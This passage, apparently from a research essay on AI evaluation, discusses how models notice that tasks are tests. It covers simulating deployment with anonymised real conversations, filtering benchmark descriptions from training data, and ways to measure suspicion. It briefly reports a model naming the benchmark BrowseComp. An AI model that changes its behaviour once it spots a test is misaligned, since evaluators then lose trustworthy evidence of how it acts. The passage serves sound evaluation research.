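Starting from real requests can make a task less suspicious. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes identifying details and uses them to simulate how a new model would behave. The requests keep their vague wording and odd context. This method suits conversations better than website tasks, where an agent may take steps that weren't recorded. It also requires access to private conversations, which few outside researchers have.

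Developers could also filter descriptions of specific tests out of the training data, as Cam (2026) proposes in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*. A model that had never read about BrowseComp could hardly have identified it by name before searching for it. But Cam says the case for filtering still rests largely on intuition, and filtering wouldn't stop a model from noticing that a request is strange.

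Benchmark makers can at least measure how much the suspicion matters. They could mix their tasks with real requests, have the tested model classify each one as a test or a real request, and rewrite the test tasks it identifies correctly. They could also run the same tasks with and without a sentence stating the test's purpose, as in the experiments above. If the sentence changes the results, the agent's behaviour depends on the purpose it attributes to the task, and moving the test to a live website won't fix that.
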